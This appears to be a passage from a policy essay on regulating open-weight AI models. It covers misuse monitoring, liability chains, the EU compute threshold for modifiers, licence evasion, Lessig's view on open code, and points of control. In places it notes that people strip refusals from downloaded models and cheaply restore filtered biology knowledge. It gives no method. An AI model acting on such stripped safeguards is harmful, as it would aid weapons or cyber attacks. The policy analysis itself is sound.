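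Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring misuse of open models indirectly. Abuse of similar closed services may show how people misuse downloaded models, and researchers can examine altered versions that people post publicly. Developers can also hide identifying marks in the weights, though attackers can remove them with some effort. These methods may reveal general patterns, but they probably won't detect a particular gang using a private copy.

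Liability is also hard to assign. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital. The criminal is the most to blame but is often anonymous, abroad or out of money. The person who removed the refusals may have no money either. The original developer can pay but had no control over what the others did. Tse and colleagues treat the question of who should be responsible as unsettled.

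The EU's partial answer is that anyone who changes a model enough can become its legal provider and take on the duties for the change. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Heron would be 8 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Even restoring the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out took less than 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. By that measure, many of the most dangerous modifications would be hundreds of times too small to meet the threshold.

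Contracts don't fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, even though Meta's licence forbade it. People who upload altered versions of a model also often leave out the restrictions on its use.

Finally, a foreign developer may ignore the rule. The EU can fine a company that sells in Europe, but a laboratory with no European revenue has much less to lose. A ban on domestic use is also hard to enforce once users can keep the model on their own machines, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out. A rule might then mainly discourage developers willing to follow it, while the most capable open models came from elsewhere.

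### Lessig's worry

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, described this tension in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that open code limits what governments can do. If a government orders a company to build surveillance into a closed program, every customer gets the surveillance, whereas somebody can publish a version of an open program without it. Lessig largely welcomed this check on state power.

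In *The Economist* in July 2024, Lessig argued that not all AI models should be freely available, because the risk of catastrophe grows with their capability. This is consistent with what he wrote in 1999. The freedom that lets people remove a government's surveillance from a program also lets them remove the safeguards from a model. A society that publishes a model's weights gives up both kinds of control, and he thinks that is too much to give up if the model is dangerous enough.

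One reply is that a government that can't control the weights can still regulate the people and companies that distribute, host or use them. Most people download models from a few large platforms, and those who can't afford the hardware for the biggest models have to rent it. Tse and colleagues consider platforms and the businesses that deploy models the main remaining points of control. A platform can remove versions that somebody has altered to make weapons or sexual images, and a company that rents out hardware can check who its customers are. These controls work best for very large models. As smaller ones become more capable, more people will be able to run a dangerous model at home. Models can also spread without a platform, as LLaMA did by torrent.

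Governments can also regulate users. Fraud and hacking are illegal whichever model a criminal uses, and the proposed American procurement rules would govern what agencies and their suppliers may run. Such rules influence hospitals, banks and software companies, which have something to lose, but have much less effect on an anonymous gang. That is why Amodei thought a ban on business use would not achieve its purpose.

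Stronger defences work against everyone, including people with a stolen closed model or a foreign open one. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Governments can pay for faster repairs to hospital software. Tse and colleagues include such defences in their measure of resilience, so a country that improves them can also accept more open releases.

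This is a good answer to Lessig when an attacker still needs something that others can withhold, such as DNA from a supplier, or when victims can protect themselves quickly. It is much less convincing if a model lets someone make a weapon from ordinary materials, because Amodei estimates that the defence would take years.
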